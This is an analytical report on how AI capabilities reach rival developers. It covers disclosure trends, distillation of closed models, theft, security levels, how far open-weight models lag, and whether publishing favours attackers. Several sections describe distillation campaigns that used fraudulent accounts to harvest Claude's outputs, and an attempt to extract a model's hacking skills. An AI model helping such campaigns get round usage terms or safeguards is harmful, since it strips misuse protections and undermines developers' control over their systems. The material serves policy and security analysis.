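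He also expected that, for at least five years, other developers would keep responding to closed leading labs by being more open. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had all said they wanted to give researchers the access that the leading labs were denying them. Cottier gave a 70% chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to share what it had built. Four years later, that forecast is holding up well. Raschka estimates that Moonshot's open weights are about three months behind the best closed models. However, commercial motives now seem to matter at least as much as researchers' frustration.

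Cottier thought this source of openness would more likely than not shrink substantially after five years, around the end of 2027, either because the leaders had pulled too far ahead or because even developers willing to release their models had come to see release as too dangerous. He suggested studying DALL-E and the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero next, but nobody appears to have repeated his method on them or on any later language model.

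## How do capabilities reach rivals when developers publish little?

Developers trying to match GPT-3 could read in OpenAI's paper how large the model was and how OpenAI had trained it, but such details are usually unpublished for today's leading models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code, and only four were fully open-source. Rivals still keep catching up, either by working things out for themselves or by learning from the leaders in other ways.

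### How much less do developers publish?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Developers revealed least about their training data, their computing resources, and how people use the finished models.

The drop from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition covered different companies and asked different questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team also set stricter criteria for several indicators. But some developers did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the amount of computing used to build its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

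Open weights don't guarantee open methods either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all released the weights of their main models, scored an average of 30 in 2025. The group averages that Wan and colleagues report imply an average of about 40 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose main models were closed. Rivals don't necessarily learn more from these four, because only 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing and other resources that go into a model, and a rival can learn more from one good technical paper than from a dozen disclosures about usage policies.

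A developer can also publish much of its model's output but little about the model itself. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mathematicians can check these proofs and build on them. But a proof doesn't show how to build the model that produced it, so a rival developer learned mainly that such a model was possible and that OpenAI had one.

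### What a demonstration gives away

Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make a developer start a project. Suppose a developer thinks that a $100 million project has a 20% chance of success and would bring in $300 million if it worked. The expected return is $60 million, so the developer doesn't start. If a rival's success raises the estimated chance to 50%, the expected return becomes $150 million and the project looks worthwhile, even though the developer has learned nothing about how to do it.

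Sometimes a product also reveals the general idea behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who uses one can see it doing this, but a subtle improvement to the training process may leave no trace in a model's behaviour.

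OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about four months later. This shows that once an idea is visible, a rival can release a similar model within months even if the method is secret. It is unclear how much the idea alone helped DeepSeek, because the company may already have been working on something similar, and US agencies say that it also trained R1 on the outputs of American models.

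### What researchers take with them

An algorithmic insight is a piece of knowledge about how to design or train a model, such as a new architecture, a better way to clean data, or the discovery that one training setting matters and another doesn't. Many insights fit into a few sentences. Helen Toner told senators in April that researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one employer to another (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

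An employee hired from another developer can bring the general method, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and knowledge of what failed. Papers rarely report failures, so a rival may sometimes learn more from hiring than it would from publication. But an employee can't memorize a model's weights, a large dataset, or tens of thousands of lines of training code. The new employer also needs enough chips to use what it learns.

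An insight can also outlast the model it came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that learned of this technique before publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but it could have made any language model it trained much more useful.

The RAND report also gives a rough idea of how much computing insights save. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer cut off from a year of this progress would therefore need almost three times as much computing to get the same result. In practice, no developer is completely cut off, because other companies and universities still publish and engineers find many improvements independently.

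Cottier's study of GPT-3 included one researcher's move from OpenAI to DeepMind, but a single case can't show how much time such moves save the new employer. Measuring that would require knowing what each person knew when they left and what the new employer already had.

### What paid access gives away

Anyone who can use a model can also collect its answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it has ordinary uses. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into smaller and cheaper ones. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

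In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It counted over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* gave much larger counts. All the figures in the table are minimums.

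| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
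| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges with Claude in two weeks in July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also include more than training data, since Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the replies.

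These accusations come from a competitor, Anthropic, which uses them to argue for limits on chip sales to China. But other American developers report the same thing. OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In China's state-run Global Times, Tian Feng responded to an earlier accusation against Alibaba by saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of training on purchased transcripts of Claude's answers. He disputes Anthropic's motives and the importance of the practice more than whether the exchanges took place.

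Distillation can't supply everything a new model needs. If each exchange contained 1,000 words (an invented figure, and coding sessions can be much longer), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion words. Toner says leading developers' text collections run to several trillion words, and 151 billion is about 3% of five trillion. Transcripts are more useful in the later stages of training, when a smaller number of good examples can teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted these abilities, and warns that Claude's safeguards against misuse don't transfer with them.

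The transcripts show how Claude answers, but not its weights or how Anthropic trained it, so a developer that relies on them may need new ones whenever Anthropic improves Claude. It can get them quickly, though. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Despite this dependence, a distiller could build a model that is better overall than any it learned from, because it can learn coding from one leader and mathematics from another, and add its own research. But it can't distil a capability until somebody offers that capability to customers.

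### Is distillation why Chinese developers follow so closely?

Toner found strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models and that this helps them, but considered it unlikely to be the "sole—or even primary" factor in how quickly they follow. Distillation replaces or speeds up only some stages of training. Chinese researchers also produce their own ideas, and companies can acquire other people's ideas through hiring or theft.

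Five months later, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) reached a different conclusion, describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the transcripts, not how much they gained from them, and a developer may collect millions for a modest gain if they are cheap.

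The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. GPT-5 could at most have helped with later versions, so this part of the agencies' account needs correcting or explaining.

Toner spoke before Anthropic published its larger counts, so distillation may matter more now than it did then. Her judgement still fits the public evidence better. Anthropic says its own tests showed significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which supports her view that distillation helps. But the tests don't establish whether distillation matters more than research, hiring or chips. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the transcripts, then comparing the difference in performance with the gap between Chinese and American developers.

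A closed model can help a competitor even without distillation. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to work on new model designs. Claude did some of the work of an engineer, and Alibaba didn't need to train a model on Claude's answers. As models get better at AI research, this kind of help may speed up rivals who buy access more than distillation does.

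### Why developers can't simply close this route

Stopping distillation requires distinguishing it from ordinary use, and Toner points out that stricter checks will also block some legitimate customers. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) argues that the grey market through which Chinese users reach American models will survive most government measures, because students, programmers and companies pay for it as well as AI developers. Uren thinks that temporary US export controls on two of Anthropic's models probably did stop distillation of those models, but only because the controls stopped nearly everyone from using them.

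Safeguards on one model can also lead rivals to try extracting capabilities from other models. Anthropic says its Fable model's safeguards made Zhipu give up trying to extract the model's hacking skills and turn to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. If several developers offer a capability, a rival needs only one of them to protect it poorly.

Some defences against copying make closed models less informative for everybody. Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning because the full version is more useful for training a competing model, so honest researchers can't see the full reasoning either.

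### What can a thief get?

The value of a theft depends on what the thief takes. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole information about how the company designs its models. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about Google's AI chips. In January 2026 a jury convicted him, the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner cites all three cases as examples of stolen trade secrets.

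None of these thefts gave anyone a finished model. The messages could help a developer that already had chips and engineers. Chip designs are of little use without access to one of the few factories that can make them, and Mercor's data could improve a model only if someone paid to train it. Stolen weights would be more useful, because the thief could skip the research and the training run, but would still need hardware to run the model.

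We only know about thefts that somebody discovered and disclosed. A developer that suddenly catches up may have stolen something, or may just have done good research, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### What would it cost to protect insights?

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't do that with insights, which are in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. Many employees need these insights to do their jobs. The most valuable insights can also be simple. Experts at a workshop held for the RAND report noted that someone could have given away the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a conversation at a party.

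Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The budgets below are the maximum they assume an attacker at each level would spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | $1,000 | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
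| 3 | Criminal group or disgruntled employee | $1 million | Formal secrecy classes, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading state agency | $10 million | Travel limits, remote work only from approved places, company review of publications |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | $1 billion | Isolated sites, possibly with living quarters, and no remote work on protected insights |

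The main principle is to divide insights into compartments so that no one person knows everything. This limits what any departing employee or spy can take, but it also stops colleagues from combining ideas. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a restriction that is especially hard in AI research, according to the report. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection is necessary against a determined state and that it is expensive, but they disagreed about whether it is worth it for a given company.

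The race example from the first section shows how this can affect a lead. Developer A produces 10 units of research a month, developer B produces 8, and the capability takes 120 units. Suppose a fifth of A's work reaches B even though A publishes nothing.

| A's security | A finishes (months) | B finishes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Halves the leakage, slows A by 2% | 12.2 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
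| Stops the leakage, slows A by 10% | 13.3 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Stops the leakage, slows A by 20% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, measures that slow A only slightly give it almost two thirds of the lead it would get from complete protection that slowed it by 10%. If complete protection slows A by 20%, the lead disappears again and protection only delays both developers. Anyone who mainly wants more time before the capability arrives might prefer that outcome, but a company that wants to win won't choose it.

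Developers may also protect themselves less than the public would like. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that a company pays for its own security, while others suffer part of the harm from a theft. It notes that Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2 of RAND's earlier scale for protecting weights. That is well below what the scale requires to defend against a state agency.

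### Open and closed are not opposites

Models of openness usually let a developer choose how much its rivals learn. In reality the developer controls some routes and not others.

| Can a rival learn by... | Weights and methods public | Closed model on sale, methods secret | Model kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading how the developer trained it? | Yes | No | No |
| downloading it? | Yes | No | No |
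| distilling it? | Yes | Yes | Not without a leak |
| hiring the developer's staff? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| theft? | No need | Yes | Yes |
| knowing that it is possible? | Yes | Yes | If the news gets out |

Secrecy probably slows rivals down. Hiring someone or running experiments often takes longer than reading a paper, and small developers may lack both the money to hire the right people and the computing to run the experiments. But nobody has measured how much secrecy has lengthened the leaders' leads since they stopped publishing their methods. Followers took about two years to release a model comparable to GPT-3 and now trail by months, so secrecy has clearly not stopped them. The gap might be even shorter if the leaders still published their methods.

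Outsiders can't test the effect of secrecy by comparing how quickly rivals match published and secret insights, because they don't know which secret insights exist or when a developer found them. They also may not know that a rival has matched one if the rival keeps it secret too.

### How unreleased models hide the lead

Models spend months in internal use before release, and the delay differs between developers. This makes release dates a poor guide to who had a capability first. If both developers eventually release a comparable model, the real lag between them is

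real lag = lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

The GPT-3 and Gopher papers appeared 19 months apart, but this formula gives a real lag of about 14 months. Today's holding times are mostly unknown. The following examples all have a public lag of three months.

| Leader held its model for | Follower held its model for | Real lag |
|---|---|---|
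| 6 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1 month |

A developer of open-weight models has some reason to release quickly, since its model attracts less attention once a better one is available. If it does, its real lag behind closed developers is longer than it looks. But this is a guess about motives, and a follower may also have a stronger model that it hasn't shown.

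Delaney and Acharya expected in 2025 that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't use it. Keeping such a model in-house also delays distillation by rivals, while the leader can use it to build the next one. The leader's internal lead might therefore grow even if the lag between public models stays the same. But security can fail, as in July 2025, when a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

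Some hidden leads can never be measured because the developer never releases the model or releases only a weaker version. OpenAI's October manuscripts showed that it had an unusually strong mathematical model, but they didn't show when the model had reached that level. A rival that had an equally good model but had published no manuscripts would have looked months behind.

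## How far behind are open-weight models, and what does the gap show?

Outsiders can check when an open-weight model first does as well as a closed one, though they can't see when a secret method reaches a rival. When an open-weight model gets a given score, its lag is the number of days since a closed model first scored at least that high.

Raschka did this with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a scale meant for comparing models released years apart. His figures for December 3, 2026, cover the best open-weight model overall and the best American one:

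| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Date it did so | Lag when the weights came out (days) | Lag on December 3 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 175 | 177 |

The lag at release measures how long that level of capability was available only from closed developers. The lag today measures how old the best downloadable capability is, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If Kimi's successor takes 100 days, about as long as K3.1 Pro took to follow Kimi K3, the lag will rise from 64 days to 164 and average 114 over that period.

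The result also depends on the release date used. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, twelve days before it released the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot as a company was therefore at most 52 days behind by this measure.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Models released two years apart have rarely taken the same tests. Artificial Analysis gets round this with item response theory, a method from school examinations. A model with ability θ that attempts a question of difficulty δ succeeds with probability

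*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar method for whole benchmarks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory too. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where every 400 additional points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

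### Why the estimates range from two months to ten

The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag on its general index over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index of hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of task length, which is the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which are at least partly private.

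| Source | What it compares | Open-weight models | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend up to September 2026 | 4.4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
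| CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | First to reach each score | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | First to reach each score | 8–10 |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates its index many times on resampled data, and treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. For instance, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but counts as level because its true score could plausibly have been between 148 and 159. If Epoch required a higher score instead of a statistical tie, its estimate of the gap would rise from four months to six.

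The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing any results, found that the model was eight months behind. The model scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions, where GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. It scored 44% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

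Open-weight models may do worse on private tests because developers can train on public questions or very similar ones. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's figure, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results.

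The gap also depends on the field being tested, but the sources disagree about how. Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests the opposite. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and a newer one, from February 2026, in hacking. Results also vary by task within hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at exploiting them.

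AISI's range of four to seven months also comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

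A model's score also depends on how much it may write while working. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that put open models 5.7 months behind in hacking. In the same study, one closed model could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the rate of progress that Lyptus measured, an improvement of that size takes about ten months, which is longer than the lag. A fair comparison therefore has to give both models similar budgets.

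Estimates with similar lags can also imply different gaps in capability. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on its index corresponded roughly to a doubling of task length when the index launched. Its average gap of 8 points would mean that closed models could handle tasks three times as long as open-weight models could. Mozilla's fit gives nearly the same lag but implies tasks only 1.7 times as long.

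The private tests seem the best guide for a general comparison because they are harder to prepare for. They suggest that open-weight models were more than half a year behind in spring 2026. The strongest open-weight models have improved a lot since then, and no equally broad private comparison includes Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Is the gap shrinking?

The size of the gap and whether it is growing depend on the measure. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew on both public and private benchmarks. But AISI, using other groups' data, earlier reported that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

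AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months, for models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The decline then seems to have stopped. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the gap has "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, a lag of about five months.

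*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds a much clearer trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and gives each its own benchmarks, because tests stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. It finds that in each later era, open models took half as long to match the era's first closed model as they had in the era before.

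A leader can keep or extend its overall lead even if rivals quickly match its first breakthrough. Suppose a closed developer releases the first model of an era in month 0 and a better one in month 2. Open models match the first in month 4, after a four-month delay, and the second in month 12, after a ten-month delay. Cloutier and colleagues measure only the delay for each era's first model, and with three eras they could observe it halving at most twice.

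How large a lag looks also depends on which releases are compared. In *How far behind are open models*, the gap is smallest at R1, but in Raschka's list of launches, R1's lag of 130 days was longer than the lags of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days) and Kimi K3 in 2026 (95 days).

In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla calls its fit simplified, and such a small difference in trends can easily come from which models METR happened to test.

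A lag that stays the same in months can mean a growing difference in capability if progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put Kimi K3 about six months behind, a shorter lag than for earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now". Raschka's scores fit this. If Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored about the same as the open-weight models that later matched them, the closed frontier rose by about 14 points in the twelve weeks before September 1 and by about 31 in the thirteen weeks after.

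*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in hacking tests in July, the best closed models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in none.

These estimates don't show that open-weight models are catching up in general. The best evidence of a shrinking gap is in hacking, where AISI ran its own tests throughout. Even there, the gap seems to have stopped shrinking.

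### How long could a leader wait?

One useful comparison for the gap is the six months that a developer needs for control work in Bostrom's example. Another is in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The legislation he outlined for leading developers would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

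| Lag | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (64 days) | Fits | Too long | Too long |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 (93 days) | Fits | Just fits | Too long |
| Epoch's general average (4 months) | Fits | Fits | Too long |
| Barry's hacking estimate (6–7 months) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro (8 months) | Fits | Fits | Fits |

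The table suggests that a leader could often wait two or three months and stay ahead of open-weight models, but it is doubtful that it could wait six. The table is only a rough guide, because a leader that stops may have more or less time than the lag. By Mozilla's trends, a follower 4.4 months behind would need only 3.1 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because open models improve faster. But a follower that relies on distilling the leader's new models would slow down without them.

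The most urgent threat to a leader's position may also come from another closed developer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's best model close behind. Either Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore lose first place if it waited and the other did not, even if open-weight models were a year behind.

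This comparison would change if a law made all the leading American companies wait. They would not need a lead over each other, and the lag of developers the law didn't cover would matter more. Since most strong open-weight models are Chinese, Kimi's 93-day lag is more relevant to Amodei's proposal than to a company that pauses on its own.

Amodei's wait would start when a developer had the stronger model, possibly before release, whereas the public lag starts at release. A model with the same average score may also be worse at the one task that makes waiting necessary, such as AI research.

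In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use its lead by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, so that they could find and fix software flaws before others caught up. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model also had strong cyber capabilities. They work with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution was useful, but Barry's estimate of the lag in hacking is similar.

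### Why a lag doesn't measure the effect of openness

Open-weight developers would lag behind even if everyone published everything, as long as they had fewer chips. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computing used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower. That lag is consistent both with Moonshot having been delayed by a lack of computing power and with it having stayed close by learning from other developers.

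The effect of distillation is equally hard to separate out. Moonshot AI attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own changes in architecture and denies that the model is a distilled copy, despite Anthropic's accusations. We can't infer from a three-month lag how much distillation or the changes in architecture contributed.

A company can also create a lag by choosing what to release. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a bigger gap than the average between open and closed models in early 2026. OpenAI's closed o3-mini had reached 141.6 more than six months earlier. Since OpenAI made all three models, the lag doesn't show that it lacked knowledge or talent.

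Conversely, the measured open-weight lag can grow when a company stops releasing weights. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on December 3 could have been as high as Ergo's 177 days, even though Moonshot would have been just as capable.

It is also hard to separate openness from nationality. CAISI presents its eight-month gap as one between American and Chinese models, not between closed and open ones. For the period since mid-2024, *How far behind are open models* gets almost the same results when it counts only Chinese open models. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch's index in spring 2026, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 three weeks later. If openness alone caused the gap, closed Chinese models should have been nearer the frontier than open ones.

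Being American doesn't guarantee a shorter lag either, since Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi. These companies differ in chips, staff, experience and strategy, and there are too few of them to separate the causes statistically. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

An experiment could vary access and keep everything else the same. Suppose a funder gives 40 teams of similar skill the same chips, budget and starting code, and asks each to match a model none of them has seen. It assigns them at random to four groups of ten:

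| Group | What its teams receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model's test scores |
| 2 | The scores and a paper on how the developer trained it |
| 3 | The scores and paid access to its answers |
| 4 | The scores and the weights |

Group 4 could match the model at once because it would have the weights, so the funder would set it a harder target and compare it with teams given the same target but only the scores. The difference between groups 1 and 2 would show how much time publishing the method saves, and the difference between groups 1 and 3 would show how much time distillation saves. If group 1 took ten months on average and group 2 took seven, publishing the method would save three months.

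Repeating the experiment with ten times as many chips per team would test whether published methods help rich or poor developers more, a question Bostrom could not settle. If the paper saved the teams with more chips five months and the other teams only one, publishing it would widen the gap between them.

Nobody could afford to do this experiment with 40 of today's largest training runs. Results from smaller models might not hold for larger ones, because some methods may help only at a large scale. The participants would also have to know nothing about the target beyond what the funder gave them, which is hard to arrange in a field where people talk to each other and change jobs.

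A field experiment would be a cheaper way to measure how much publication speeds up adoption by rivals. A leading developer could take 40 insights of similar value, randomly choose 20 to publish immediately, and hold back the rest for six months. An auditor with confidential access to rivals' records would note when each rival began using each insight. Rivals' chips, staff and distillation would be the same for both sets, so publication would be the main systematic difference. If rivals adopted the published insights after two months on average and the others after five, publication would have brought adoption forward by three months.

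That figure would still not show how much the leader's advantage had changed, because that also depends on how much each insight improved a rival's model. The first 20 papers might contain hints about the other 20, which would make publication look less important than it is. The rivals would also have to open their records to an auditor, even though the results might persuade the leader to publish less.

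Comparing companies before and after they change policy is easier but gives weaker evidence. Alibaba, for example, kept its flagship model closed when the model had become more competitive. If its rivals then slowed down, the cause could have been losing access to Alibaba's weights or a shortage of chips. A change forced by something unrelated to the race, such as a court order, would be a better test, as long as similar developers elsewhere were unaffected.

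## Does publishing help attackers or defenders first?

A developer's lead can also protect people outside the race. If a developer learns how to break into a widely used program, publishing the method helps attackers exploit the flaw but also helps defenders fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for working out which side gains more. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, which may outweigh some loss of security.

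### Five questions to ask before publishing

Their list of factors comes down to five questions:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from each other?
2. Could attackers use it? Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money, equipment or skill.
3. Would defenders learn anything new? A warning about a hidden weakness is worth more than a warning about an obvious one.
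4. Does an effective defence exist?
5. How quickly would people adopt it? The owner of a website can protect every user with one change, but somebody has to replace locks door by door.

Publishing does the most harm when attackers could not have made a discovery themselves but can easily use it, and the most good when defenders did not know about the problem and can fix it quickly.

Moderately capable attackers gain the most from publication, because the most capable would have found the knowledge on their own and the least capable can't apply it. Which attackers fall in this middle group depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight helps strong groups that came close to finding it themselves, code helps groups that couldn't have written it, and weights help groups that can't afford to train the model.

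Researchers often defend a risky publication by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten labs each publish because the other nine probably will, each may be right that its own paper matters little, but together they release something that all ten could have withheld.

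### A flaw with a patch and a lock without one

Researchers who find a flaw in a program often warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. This tends to favour defenders because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, because software flaws are common and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

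In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key locks used in offices, hotels and apartment buildings. Anyone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key that opened them all. The only simple fix that fully worked was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to replace the locks by hand. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible for publishing the weakness.

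Suppose that attackers and defenders each become ready on a single date. The period of danger is then the time between the attackers' date and the defenders' date. With invented dates, publishing can shorten that period for a software flaw and lengthen it for a lock:

| | Attackers ready (month) | Defenders ready (month) | Months of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, nobody publishes | 6 | 12 | 6 |
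| Software flaw, published at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Master-key lock, nobody publishes | 60 | 120 | 60 |
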